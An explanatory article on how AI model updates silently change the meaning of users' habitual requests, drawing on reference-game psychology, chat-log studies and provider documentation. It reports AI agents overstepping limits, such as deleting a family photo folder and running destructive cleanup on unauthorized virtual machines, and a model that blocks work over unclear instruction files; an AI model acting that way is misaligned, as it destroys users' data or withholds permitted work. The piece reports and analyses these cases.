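# How model updates break the private conventions users build with AI assistants

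## What a private convention is and what an update changes

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on very large collections of text to answer written requests. Increasingly, they also act on a user's files and accounts. Companies replace these models often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for March 2026 list three new models, a revision of one of them thirteen days after its release, and the withdrawal of three older models. People who use an assistant every day adapt to its model, and some of what they have learned can stop working when that model is replaced. In *What to expect when models change*, a help page for ChatGPT users, OpenAI acknowledges that even subtle changes in a model's replies may affect workflows.

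Suppose a user asks an assistant about once a week to "tidy the folder" where a project's documents pile up. Each time, the assistant moves old files into an archive and deletes nothing. After some months, the user stops checking the result. Then the provider, the company that runs the model, replaces it with a new one. The user types the same request, and the new model deletes the old files and reports that the folder is tidy. No error message appears, and "tidy" can mean either action in ordinary English.

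The example is invented, but people have reported similar losses. The AI Incident Database records a February 2026 allegation by the investor Nick Davidov, who had asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent that works on a user's computer, to organize his wife's desktop and delete temporary Office files. He said it deleted a folder with some 15 years of family photos, which he later recovered with help from Apple. There is no indication in the record that a model update was involved, so the case shows how large the damage can be but not what an update would add.

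In this example, "tidy the folder" is a *private convention*, which is a word, phrase, format or habit whose working meaning one user has learned from experience with a particular model. The deletion came from a *silent reinterpretation*, in which a new model version interprets the same input differently without an error or notice to the user. A *model version* is one fixed set of trained weights that a provider offers under a name. Weights are the numbers that determine how a model turns input into output.

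The user never told the assistant to keep the old files. Archiving was the old version's *default behaviour*, what a model does when its instructions leave a matter open. The request was an example of *underspecification*, which Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, define as leaving out a requirement that matters, so that several inconsistent behaviours would satisfy the prompt. They wrote 60 plausible requirements for three tasks, included some in the prompts, left others out, and measured how often models met each one. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time, so users are often right to leave requirements out. Across successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, however, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost twice the share for stated ones.

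Yang and colleagues tested prompts of the kind that developers build into applications. They regard underspecification as a smaller problem for ordinary users, whose prompts are mostly one-off. But a user with a private convention sends the same words repeatedly and relies on getting the same result, much as a developer does. It is reasonable to expect the same weakness in private conventions, though the experiment did not measure it.

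### What a reply depends on

The user's message is only one of the things that determine a reply, and the provider controls several of the others.

| What shapes the reply | What it is | Can the provider change it without the user acting? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The trained model itself | Yes, unless a developer has requested one fixed version by its exact name (*pinning*) |
| System prompt | Text that the provider places ahead of every conversation | Yes |
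| Settings | For example, how long the model reasons before it answers | Yes |
| Router | Software that picks which model answers | Yes |
| Instruction file | Saved text that a model reads at the start of its work, such as custom instructions or a project's AGENTS.md | The text stays, but the model that reads it can change |
| Memory | Notes about the user that carry over between conversations | The notes carry over, but the model that reads them can change |
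| Conversation history | The earlier turns of the exchange | Yes, in how much of it reaches the model |

A provider can change a model's weights without changing its name. On February 10, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant, its model for quick answers, and kept the name. Developers accessed it as "gpt-5.2-chat-latest", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026). That name is an *alias*, which the provider can point at a different version without the user changing anything.

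System prompts can change independently of model versions. Anthropic publishes its Claude apps' system prompts, and the programmer Simon Willison keeps a dated history of them. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) notes that Anthropic revised Opus 4's prompt twice without giving the model a new version number. He also found that the published text omits instructions for particular features and tools.

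A model's protective habit can come from its prompt or its weights, and the user cannot tell which. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes a case similar to the folder example. OpenAI had deployed earlier models with extra cautious prompting so that they would not overwrite users' work. For GPT-5.6, it dropped that prompting and trained the caution into the model. The largest version, Sol, scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites, but matched it when the test also counted whether the model finished the task.

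Little-known settings also matter. In January 2026 OpenAI lowered the "Extended" thinking time for GPT-5.2 by mistake and restored it on February 4, so users who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it for over three weeks. A router can also leave users unsure which model is answering. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it sent some prompts to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that even professional testers could not readily tell which of the two they were getting.

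The user's own material mostly survives these changes. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on March 11, 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on a newer model. This was convenient, but it was also part of the problem, because the newer model had to interpret any understanding the user had reached with the old one.

### A formal statement

Let I_v(m, c) be how model version v acts on message m in context c. The context covers the system prompt, settings, instruction files, memory and history. If there is a router, it selects v. Let E(m) be what the user has learned to expect from message m.

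- The convention holds when I_v(m, c) matches E(m).
- It breaks when a new version v′ replaces v and I_v′(m, c) no longer matches E(m).
- It breaks silently when, in addition, no error or notice tells the user.

The user's expectation E depends only on m, what the user typed. Users often do not know which version answered, and they see only part of the context. When the version v changes, E does not change.

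A version can match a convention to a greater or lesser degree, because it can act differently on the same request from one day to the next. A version that deletes files one time in twenty when asked to tidy a folder would still have just under a 5% chance (0.95^60) of tidying sixty folders without a deletion. A long record without deletions is therefore weaker evidence of a firm rule than it seems, and a single surprising deletion is weak evidence that an update changed anything.

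A provider can also break a convention by changing c while v stays fixed. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three such changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. It introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. It also added a system-prompt line limiting the length of replies, which it withdrew after four days, when a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. When users complained that Claude had become worse, Anthropic at first found the complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its own evaluations did not reproduce the problems. A single user who remembers a few dozen exchanges would find it much harder to work out what happened.

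A general announcement of an update does not count as notice here, and a break is still silent if users aren't told that a phrase of theirs has changed its meaning. OpenAI announced the February update to GPT-5.2 Instant, promising replies "more measured and grounded in tone". A user who read that would learn that something had changed, but not what the model now does with a folder. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on managing such updates, finds that providers publish release notes but rarely disclose which behaviours got worse, so developers have to infer the effects afterwards.

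A better average score doesn't protect a private convention either. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined five updates within model families on six benchmarks and found that an update can raise average accuracy even though the new version fails some cases that the old one handled. No single measure, such as the new model's confidence, predicted which cases would fail. Benchmarks have an answer key, but a private convention has none outside the user's experience, so a test of folder-tidying might well pass both the model that archives and the one that deletes.

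### How a break shows itself

The safest outcome is a visible error, because the work stops and the developer knows where to look. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists several such errors for developers moving to its newest models. On most platforms, for example, a request that declares the earlier tool for operating a computer gets a "400 error", the code a web service returns when it rejects a faulty request.

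A visibly worse answer is harder to trace, but the user can still react to it. People noticed and reported the forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices that the Claude Code bug caused.

When a model does something plausible that the user did not mean, the user gets no such signal. The same guide describes a mild case. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high, so a request that omits the setting runs one level higher after the switch. Anthropic warns that "the request succeeds" and that only cost, speed and results differ. Ordinary wording can also lose its effect without a signal. Fable 5.1 usually obeyed a line such as "answer directly without deliberating", but in Anthropic's tests the line did not stop Fable 5.2 from deliberating at medium effort and above. The folder example is a much more serious case of the same problem.

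### When a break is an alignment failure

Alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act as people intend, and many broken conventions have little to do with it. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns developers that GPT-6 Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask for clarification instead of making an assumption. It suggests telling the model to treat "can you..." as a request to do the work, not just to confirm that it can. A user who is used to immediate action will find the extra questions tiresome, but will lose only time.

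A break counts as an alignment failure when it causes the system to act without permission, cross a limit the user set, drop a warning the user relied on, or weaken the user's checking.

Permission and limits are the clearest cases. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 rates misaligned behaviour by severity, and level 3 covers behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to", such as deleting cloud data without asking. OpenAI had both GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol continue partial conversations from its own staff's coding work, which comes close to holding m and c fixed while changing v. Sol took level 3 actions more often, though still rarely. OpenAI attributes misalignment in coding work partly to models assuming that anything the user has not clearly prohibited is allowed. In one internal case, a user authorized the deletion of three named virtual machines. Sol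 could not find them and ran a destructive cleanup on three others without asking.

Some unrequested actions are trivial compared with a deletion, which can't be undone. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* mentions that the model occasionally drafts an email nobody asked for or makes a backup branch of a code project. These actions also exceed what the user permitted, but the user can discard the draft or the branch.

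Severe damage does not prove that a model read its instructions differently. After reports in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI said that in the most common case, users had given the model full access without protective barriers, and it mistakenly deleted their home directory while trying to set up a temporary one (reproduced in Willison, 2026). That is an error in carrying out a task, and it could have happened to a user with no private conventions.

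Dropped warnings are harder to notice because the user has to notice that something is missing. The study by Yang and colleagues included a requirement that a travel assistant remind people of visa rules. Someone who has always received that reminder may take its absence to mean that no visa is needed. Models met conditional requirements of this kind by default in only 22.9% of cases. In March 2026, OpenAI presented fewer "unnecessary" caveats as an improvement in GPT-5.3 Instant. But whether a caveat is unnecessary depends on who was relying on it, which OpenAI cannot see for each user.

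An update can also remove the checks a user relies on to catch mistakes. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) compared how Claude versions treat doctests, which are short examples inside Python code that can be run to test it. Haiku 3 kept all of them, Haiku 3.5 removed all of them, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all again. A programmer who switched from Haiku 3 to Haiku 3.5 and assumed the doctests were still there would have had code without those checks.

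The new version never agreed to the private meaning, which is a reasonable objection to calling its behavior misalignment when the convention runs against the plain sense of the words. If "send it" has always produced a draft for approval, a new version that sends the message has done what the user asked. Whether the model is at fault depends largely on what information it had. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, an assistant may act only within an explicit *or implicit* agreement with the user and should minimize irreversible actions. If the history or memory contains twenty drafts that waited for approval, the implicit agreement is part of c, and a model that ignores it has failed by that standard. If no record of the habit reached the new version, the fault lies with the changeover, which removed a safeguard without notice to the user who depended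 on it. The folder example is easier to judge because, even with no record of the earlier archiving, "tidy" is weak authority for deleting files that the user may be unable to recover.

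## How users settle into habits with one model

Two people who talk often also develop shorthand, and psychologists have studied how since the 1960s. Their experiments record what both people do as they come to agree on it. When a user develops shorthand with an AI assistant, it is much less clear that the assistant takes part in an agreement.

### How two people agree on a name

The best-known experiment is from Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), *Referring as a collaborative process*. They seated two students with an opaque screen between them and gave each the same 12 cards. The cards showed figures from the Chinese puzzle game Tangram, abstract shapes with no ordinary names. One student, the director, had the cards in a set order and had to explain to the other, the matcher, how to put the matcher's cards in the same order. Each pair played six rounds in about 25 minutes, and the experimenters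 reshuffled the cards between rounds. Psychologists call this a repeated reference game.

The descriptions shrank with each round. In round one, a director described one figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front. By round four the director called it "the ice skater", and in round six said only those words. Across the eight pairs, directors went from an average of 41 words per figure to 8, and from 3.7 turns of speech to about one. The pairs made errors only 2% of the time. *Coordinating Beliefs in Conversation* (Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark, 1992) describes a pair that needed 54 words for a figure in the first round and four in the sixth.

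Descriptions would get somewhat shorter within a round even without agreed names, because fewer cards remain and the last one hardly needs describing. In round one, directors used 4.6 fewer words with each successive card. By round six, the drop was only 0.4 words per card. The agreed names now worked almost regardless of how many cards were left, as Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs expected if the pairs were relying on earlier agreement.

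To settle on these names, the director offered a description, and the matcher accepted it, questioned it or asked for more. Matchers asked for more on 36% of placements in round one and on 3% in round six. A listener can also accept a description by letting the conversation move on, though she may wrongly believe she has understood it. An earlier study by Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer found that speakers shorten their phrases only if the listener can speak in return. Chatbots reply, which may be enough to start the same process in a user.

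In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark introduced the term *conceptual pact* for a temporary agreement between two people in a conversation about how to describe something. The two also agree on how to see it, for example whether a shape is a skater or a pile of triangles.

Pacts can change with the task. Ibarra and Tanenhaus (2016), in *The Flexibility of Conceptual Pacts*, had nine pairs of students pick out the parts of an animal puzzle and then build it. One pair called a part "the wrench" while sorting and "the leg" once they were building a lion, and neither partner commented on the change. On 16 occasions, participants switched names this way, found that the part did not fit, and went back to the earlier name. They could do this smoothly because both partners knew that the task had changed. A pact therefore depends on a shared understanding of the situation as well as on the words.

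Linguists often reserve "convention" for usage that a whole community shares. A private convention with an assistant is closer to a pact between two speakers, but it can last for months, and the user may be the only one who holds to it.

### When the partner changes

In *When conceptual pacts are broken*, Metzing and Brennan (2003) tested whether a pact is specific to the two people who made it. A listener and a speaker, who was secretly working for the experimenters, referred to the same objects repeatedly and settled on names such as "the shiny cylinder". Then either the same speaker or a new one asked for one of the objects, using either the agreed name or a different one such as "the silver pipe". The experimenters measured how quickly the listener looked at the object and touched it.

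Listeners who heard the agreed name looked at the object equally quickly whoever was speaking. They were slower to look at it when the original speaker used a different name than when a new speaker did. Metzing and Brennan conclude that listeners expect a partner to keep to an agreed name unless the partner means something different. When a familiar partner switches to "the silver pipe", the listener has reason to wonder whether there is a second object, whereas a new partner who says it is just describing what is there.

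Later research supports this but finds that only part of the effect depends on the partner. In their review *Referential precedents in spoken language comprehension*, Kronmüller and Barr (2015) pool ten eye-tracking experiments and find that a new name is easier to follow when it comes from a different speaker, though this advantage appears late in comprehension. They also find that much of the influence of earlier names is the same whoever is talking. People in these games are therefore learning partly about their partner and partly just that a certain word goes with a certain thing. If users are similar, some of their habits will carry over even to a model they know to be new.

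People also adjust when they see a newcomer arrive. In *Adjusting conceptual pacts in three-party conversation* (2014), a newcomer who did not know the agreed names joined two people who did. Speakers gave longer and more hesitant descriptions when they also had to address the newcomer. Listeners' eye movements showed no adjustment in the first experiment, but in a second, stronger test, listeners stopped expecting the agreed names.

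These experiments did not replace a partner in secret, so what follows for AI users is an inference. A user who doesn't know that the model has changed has no reason to spell things out again, as those speakers did. The user will go on typing "tidy the folder" and will read the new version's replies as if the old one had written them. If the old version always reported that it had "archived" the files and the new one reports that it has "cleared" them, the user may suspect a difference in meaning, rightly or wrongly. Familiar words are more worrying, because the user would probably not doubt a report that the folder is "tidy". Listeners in the 2003 experiment did not hesitate over an agreed name even when a new speaker used it.

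### Habits in real chat logs

Private conventions form over weeks, much longer than the minutes a laboratory game lasts. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno, 2026) studied 139,535 chat sessions from 7,955 users around the world. The sessions date from April 2023 to May 2024 and come from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users agreed to share.

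The researchers used only the opening message of each session, before the conversation could shape the wording. They used a version of the data that separates each request from the words that express it. In "Please write a Python program", for example, writing the program is the request and "please" is part of the expression. They then converted each part into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings are close together, and measured the distances between a user's sessions.

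Over seven sessions, one user in the logs moved from polite sentences with "please" and "I need" to bare instructions strung together. The user also began adding "simple words only" to requests, first for a text about customer service, then for a story, then for a summary of an article. This is about as close as the published examples come to showing a private convention forming.

The general pattern was rapid settling. Among 2,032 core users, who had at least ten sessions spread over at least 15 days, the average number of different kinds of request and expression by session *i* closely followed two formulas:

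- kinds of request ≈ 0.645 × *i* + 0.898
- kinds of expression ≈ 1.004 × log(*i* + 0.768) + 0.450

The number of kinds of request grew linearly across sessions, while the number of kinds of expression levelled off early. Users typically settled on two to four kinds of expression within about five sessions. By the twentieth session, they had made about 14 kinds of request but used only three or four kinds of expression. The exact counts depend on how different two texts must be to count as different kinds, but the pattern was the same when that threshold was varied. Shuffling each user's sessions into random order almost eliminated the tendency of neighbouring sessions to grow more alike, so the narrowing does reflect the order in which people gained experience.

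Different users settled on different expressions. The average distance between users stayed at about 0.156, while the distance between one user's neighbouring sessions was between 0.08 and 0.11. If there were one best way of addressing the model, experienced users should have drifted towards it, but they did not. A short list of typical phrasings would therefore not be enough to protect users' habits during an update.

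Users also tended to reuse wording from their early sessions. The researchers chose 13 words and phrases, noted which users had used each one in their first five sessions, and counted how often it appeared in later sessions. The table gives some of the results, with the letter "b", which carries no meaning of its own, as a comparison.

| Word or phrase | Rate in later sessions, if used in the first five | Rate in later sessions, if not | Ratio |
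|---|---|---|---|
| "please" | 29% | 2.5% | 11.5 |
| "can you" | 23% | 2.0% | 11.5 |
| "help" | 17% | 1.0% | 16.3 |
| "act", as in "act as an editor" | 17% | 0.41% | 39.8 |
| "I" | 23% | 4.0% | 5.7 |
| the letter "b" | 9.7% | 4.3% | 2.2 |

Across all 13, the ratio ranged from 5.7 to 49.4. Early wording predicts later wording very well, but it may not cause it, and Zhu and colleagues make no causal claim. Habitually polite people, for example, may say "please" at the start and at the end simply because they are polite. Zhu and colleagues tried to rule this out with a regression that gives each user a separate baseline tendency, and early use still had a large effect. But the regression assumes that whether a word appeared in a user's first five sessions is unrelated to that user's baseline, and a habitually polite person violates that assumption.

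People also reserved some wording for particular purposes. The researchers sorted the sessions into six kinds of task and measured how far a user's phrasing for one kind lay from the same user's phrasing for everything else. The distance was smallest for planning and ideas, at about 10% above what random groupings would give. It was largest for social and emotional support, at nearly twice the random level and more than 25% above coding, the next highest. Users would plausibly feel changes in a model's manner most when seeking such support, though the logs contain no ratings or other feedback that could test this.

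Users whose first few expressions varied more tended to stay longer. Each increase of 0.01 in the average distance between those expressions went with about 4 to 6% more days of use. Long-term users, who have the most time to build private conventions, tended to try several ways of asking early on and then largely stopped experimenting.

The study measured wording, but a private convention, as defined earlier, also needs a learned meaning. Typing "please" in every session is a habit, but no convention breaks if a model ignores the word. Users in the logs repeat themselves enough for private conventions to form, but the logs don't show how many of the repeated phrases have a meaning specific to the user and one model version. The study also identified users by anonymized IP address, so some "users" may be several people sharing a connection.

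### The move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The same logs contain something close to a natural experiment on changing models. The WildChat site offered only GPT-3.5 until October 2023, when it added GPT-4 with an identical interface. Zhu and colleagues found 246 users who had built up experience with GPT-3.5 and then tried GPT-4.

In their last few sessions with GPT-3.5, these users' expressions hardly differed from one another, with distances near zero. Between those sessions and the same users' first few with GPT-4, the distances centred on 0.1 to 0.2, about the level of a newcomer's first attempts. A difference this large is very unlikely to arise by chance (p = 2.1 × 10⁻⁶). The researchers interpret it as a return to exploration, with settled users varying their phrasing again.

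The comparison supports a slightly weaker conclusion, that users did not simply carry their old wording over to GPT-4. It measures how far the new phrasing was from the old, not how much phrasing varied across the GPT-4 sessions. A user who dropped one fixed phrase and immediately adopted another would produce the same result as a user who was experimenting. Some people may also have used the stronger model for different tasks, and phrasing varies with the task.

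These users had chosen the new model and could see which one they were using. When a provider points an alias at a new version, users may not have chosen the change or be able to see it. How they would respond depends on why the 246 changed their wording. If the 246 did so because they knew the model was new, as the experiments with human partners would suggest, users would keep their old phrases after a hidden replacement. If they were reacting to different replies, some users would adjust without being told, but only where the difference was visible in the reply. The logs don't show which explanation is correct or how well people detect a hidden update.

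The data are also old. In 2023, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly answered questions and wrote text. A phrase can now set an agent working on someone's files, so a misunderstanding can do more damage. Users may therefore form habits differently, checking more at first or experimenting less.

### Whether the model adapts too

In the Tangram game, the director learned what the matcher would understand, and the matcher learned what the director meant. Several recent experiments have put language models in the same position.

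In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents play a Tangram game and compared them with recordings of 42 human pairs. In each round, one player described one of 20 pieces for the other to identify. They swapped roles after a correct guess. The agents had access to the full game history, including the images.

The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds, against nearly 100% for people, but people changed how they communicated much more as they played. Human pairs needed 3.93 turns per correct guess over their first 20 rounds and 2.56 over the whole session, while the agents needed 2.03 throughout. Late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, and the agents still used about 90%. People settled on names like "the batman", while GPT-5 kept giving full geometric descriptions that mentioned crowns, rectangles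 and notches. A typical agent turn was about 59 tokens (words or word fragments) long, against about 7 for a person.

The agents in a pair used many of the same words, but two strangers describing the same shape will also overlap. To test whether playing together increased the overlap, the researchers built artificial pairs by matching a round from one pair with a round from another, where both concerned the same shape at a similar stage of the game. The players in an artificial pair had experience with the shape but not with each other. Among people, the odds of shared wording were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. Among the agents, shared wording appeared in about 98% of turns in both. The agents' vocabulary came from the shapes and from GPT-5's training, and hardly at all from a pair's earlier rounds together.

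The experiment tested only one model, from August 2025, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. The game didn't reward brevity, though the human players weren't told to be brief either. The agents' sessions ended early whenever one of them gave away a piece's label, so each piece came up only 1.72 times on average, compared with 3.93 for people. No human played with an agent, the pairing that matters for private conventions between users and assistants.

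Other models behaved similarly in a game without pictures. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) asked models to describe everyday objects, such as a dustpan, six times each without naming them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and two small open models failed to form conventions. They often made their descriptions longer and introduced new words for the same object as the game went on. Instructions and examples in the prompt helped little.

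Training helped more. The researchers searched 2,000 television scripts for places where a character first mentions something at length and later refers to it briefly. They trained the two open models to prefer the long form for a first mention and the short form for a repeat. Over six rounds of the game, which was not part of their training, Gemma shortened its descriptions by 26% and Llama by 14%. Gemma's descriptions ended at 31 characters and Llama's at about 42, compared with about 17 for people. The human figure excludes the 35.5% of participants who kept changing their descriptions, apparently because they thought the task required it.

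Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, used no human training examples. They had models play picture games together and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that still led to a correct guess. With human listeners, the trained speaker shortened its messages by 41% over a game with photographs and by 29% over a game with Tangram figures, while the listeners guessed correctly more often. By the fourth mention of a photograph, people responded to it 52% faster.

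The training worked only when it rewarded both success and brevity. A speaker rewarded only for success made its messages 7% longer over the game, while one rewarded only for brevity became so terse that a simulated listener did little better than guess. The untrained models were probably verbose because ordinary training gives a model little reason to save words, whereas people shorten their phrases because talking takes effort. The results also suggest that language models' failure to form conventions isn't permanent. Vaduguru and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a model that communicates as briefly as possible may leave out something important.

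### Why the agreement is often one-sided

The model was the speaker in these training experiments, but in a private convention the user usually supplies the shorthand and the model is the listener. Models seem to do better in that role. Hua and colleagues cite earlier work in which models that could see the pictures and the history of the game identified the target almost as well as people did. So a model can often follow a user's shorthand within one conversation, because it can still read the explanation.

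Talking to a model version does not change its weights, so each new conversation starts with no trace of earlier ones unless saved instructions or memory carry something over. If a phrase still works a month later, it is often because the version's default behaviour suits the user. Only the user has adapted, by trying a few wordings, keeping one that gave good results, and learning what to expect from it.

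When a user asks an assistant to "tidy" and it archives the old files and reports success, the user can feel that they have agreed on what the word means. In human conversation, people accept a description by carrying on as if it were clear, and the assistant appears to have done the same. But the old version of the model might have archived files for anyone who typed that request, in which case the user mistook a tendency of the model for an agreement.

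Chatbots make this mistake easy because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, they give some plausible answer to almost any wording, so users get little sign that a phrase is ambiguous or that a different one would work better. The researchers also recommend that after a major update, the system should adapt to users' settled style so they don't have to change it. That is a sensible aim, but a record of the style is not enough to achieve it, since the phrase "tidy the folder" doesn't show whether the user was counting on the files being kept.

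After a model update, the user is like a Tangram director who uses round-six wording with a matcher still in round one. Human matchers in that position often stopped the director and asked for more detail. The new version can also reply with a question, but whether it does depends on its defaults, and nothing in the user's request shows that a longer explanation ever existed.

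## Where conventions are stored, and what survives a change of model

A new model version can follow a private convention only if it has access to some record of that convention. The record can be in the user's own memory, the model's default behaviour, the conversation history, or saved text such as instruction files and memory notes. An update replaces the default behaviour but doesn't affect the user's memory. Conversations and saved text usually carry over word for word, so the convention appears to have survived, but the new version may act on the same words differently.

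### What nobody wrote down

A model update doesn't affect the user's memory, but that memory may not include the part of the convention that matters. In the folder example, the user remembers that the phrase is safe to type, but may never have known that it was safe because of a rule against deleting anything.

Some conventions exist only in a model's default behaviour. Users can't copy the weights that produce it, so when a provider retires a version, they lose any behaviour that nobody described.

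The system prompt, the other source of defaults, can change just as much. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. The old prompt included instructions to write no code comments by default and to create no planning documents unless asked. The new one includes an instruction to match the comments in the surrounding code. Anthropic saw "no measurable loss on our coding evaluations", but such tests would not measure the effect on a programmer who had come to rely on uncommented code. The company announced the change in a blog post, but its published prompts don't cover Claude Code or Cowork (Willison, 2026), so users have no official text where they can look up what changed.

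### Conversations that move to a new model

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that their earlier conversations, including the interests, preferences and goals they have shared, can carry over to newer models, but that "tone or style may change". According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, conversations and projects that used the withdrawn models now default to GPT-5.3 Instant or to the Thinking and Pro versions of GPT-5.4. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that people set up with their own instructions, moved to the closest equivalent model.

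A transcript can preserve a convention that the user never stated. If it shows that the assistant archived files each of the six times the user asked it to tidy, the new model has six examples to follow. OpenAI gives no figures on how often a new model follows such examples.

Long conversations also lose detail, because the software around a model replaces older turns with a summary when the text gets too long. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns developers who write their own summarizing step that it can drop constraints, decisions and exact details. It recommends an instruction to keep preferences and boundaries "stated exactly", and to preserve the user's words more fully than the model's explanations. This protects rules the user spelled out, but it does less for a convention whose meaning lay in what the model did. A summary such as "tidied the folder", for example, doesn't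 record that tidying meant archiving.

Changing models can also discard the model's reasoning. Claude models reason in text before they reply, and a developer's software sends that text back with later requests, in units called thinking blocks, so that the model can build on it. Fable 5.2 can read thinking blocks from Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, so earlier reasoning survives a switch to the newest model. Anthropic notes that neither of those models can read Fable 5.2's blocks, so its reasoning is lost if the user switches back.

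Users don't always choose to move back down. A router, an automatic retry, or a fallback after Fable 5.2 declines a request can also switch models. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* says that a block the new model can't use "never causes an error". The system drops the block, and the model answers without that reasoning. Developers can ask for a list of the dropped blocks, but the list goes to their software, not to the person chatting. By contrast, if the software edits an earlier message and then sends the later blocks back, Fable 5.2 by default rejects the request with an error.

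The loss is usually temporary. The stored conversation does not change, so Fable 5.2 can read its own blocks again once the conversation returns to it, unless the developer's software has deleted them. The visible messages remain throughout, but a conclusion the model never put in a reply, such as that this user wants every file kept, can go missing.

### Old instructions, new reader

Custom instructions, AGENTS.md and CLAUDE.md files, and skills (saved guides that an agent loads for a particular kind of task) can stay unchanged through a model update. But OpenAI and Anthropic both tell developers to review such files when they change models.

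GPT-6 Astra follows instructions better than its predecessors, so OpenAI warns that it can be more sensitive to the contents of skills and AGENTS.md files, and "strongly" recommends auditing them. Unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill may make Astra pause and block work early. For such cases, OpenAI suggests a prompt that tells the model to name the skill file responsible, quote the relevant line, and separate what the file requires from the model's own interpretation. This shows the user how the model read the file, but only when the model recognizes that a skill has made it stop or depart from what the user wanted.

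Anthropic says that skills written for earlier models are "often too prescriptive" for Fable 5 and can make its output worse. Its guides to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 and its *Prompting best practices* give examples of stored instructions that newer models handle differently.

| Stored instruction | Why people wrote it | What can happen on a newer model |
|---|---|---|
| "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." | Earlier models used tools too little | Opus 4.5 and 4.6 use the tool too often |
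| Check the answer before finishing | To catch errors | Opus 5 checks too much, which costs time and money |
| Avoid bullet points and bold text | Earlier models overused them | Fable 5.1 leaves out structure that would help |
| "Hold all findings for the final response" | Some earlier models gave frequent updates | Fable 5.1, which gives fewer updates anyway, has another reason to stay silent |
| Explain your reasoning in the reply | To see how the model reached its answer | Fable 5 refuses, and Opus 4.8 may answer instead |

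Most of these lines corrected a habit of an earlier model, and they overcorrect once the habit is gone. The last one, about showing reasoning, can also switch the conversation from Fable 5, the model the user chose, to Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 can't read Fable 5's thinking blocks, so it has to answer without the reasoning they contain.

These are a provider's observations, and the guides don't report how often each problem occurs. An update doesn't always cause trouble. Anthropic expects prompts written for Fable 5 to work well on Fable 5.1 without changes.

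Reviewing the files is a sensible way to remove contradictions, but it can also delete a convention. When Anthropic read transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, it found single requests that contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments", because the system prompt, skills and user requests clashed. Claude could generally work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder. Anthropic now offers a command, /doctor, that trims skills and CLAUDE.md files. A line such as "never delete anything when tidying" can look too obvious to keep, even though it may be the only written record of the convention. Anthropic's advice allows for such lines, since the company recommends that skills hold the opinions and practices particular to a person or team, and accepts tight constraints in highly important areas.

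### Notes the model writes about the user

People write most instruction files themselves, but models increasingly write memory notes. Claude Code used to encourage users to add memories to CLAUDE.md with a keyboard shortcut, and now saves them on its own. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes two systems. The older one keeps a list of separate memories. The newer one continually updates a broader summary, so the stored wording can change even when the model does not.

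Users can read and correct the summary, but it leaves out some of what ChatGPT may draw on. The sources listed under a reply may also omit things that shaped it. A user therefore can't rely on either to find out whether ChatGPT has recorded what they mean by "tidy".

ChatGPT has become better at following preferences that users describe, such as being vegetarian. In OpenAI's tests, adherence rose from 55.3% in 2025 to 71.3% in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. These tests would miss many private conventions because the user never described them. The figures also compare one memory system with the next, so they don't show what happens when a new model uses notes that an old one wrote.

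### Testing one model on another's notes

Goyal and Ray (2026) tested that handover directly in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*. They distinguish the *writer*, the model that turns a history into stored memory, from the *reader*, the model that answers questions from it. After an upgrade, the new model reads the existing memory, which the old model wrote.

The test used 48 synthetic histories with 160 questions each, about plain facts, changes over time, contradictions and the like. The answers were random codes, so a model could not know them from training and had almost no chance of guessing them. Goyal and Ray stored each history in four formats:

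- **Raw history:** the complete transcript.
- **Retrieval:** the transcript cut into chunks, from which a search step picks the eight that best match each question.
- **Notes:** summaries in the writer's own words, up to a size limit.
- **Fixed-schema graph:** facts in a set form, such as project, deadline and date, where the writer fills in only the values.

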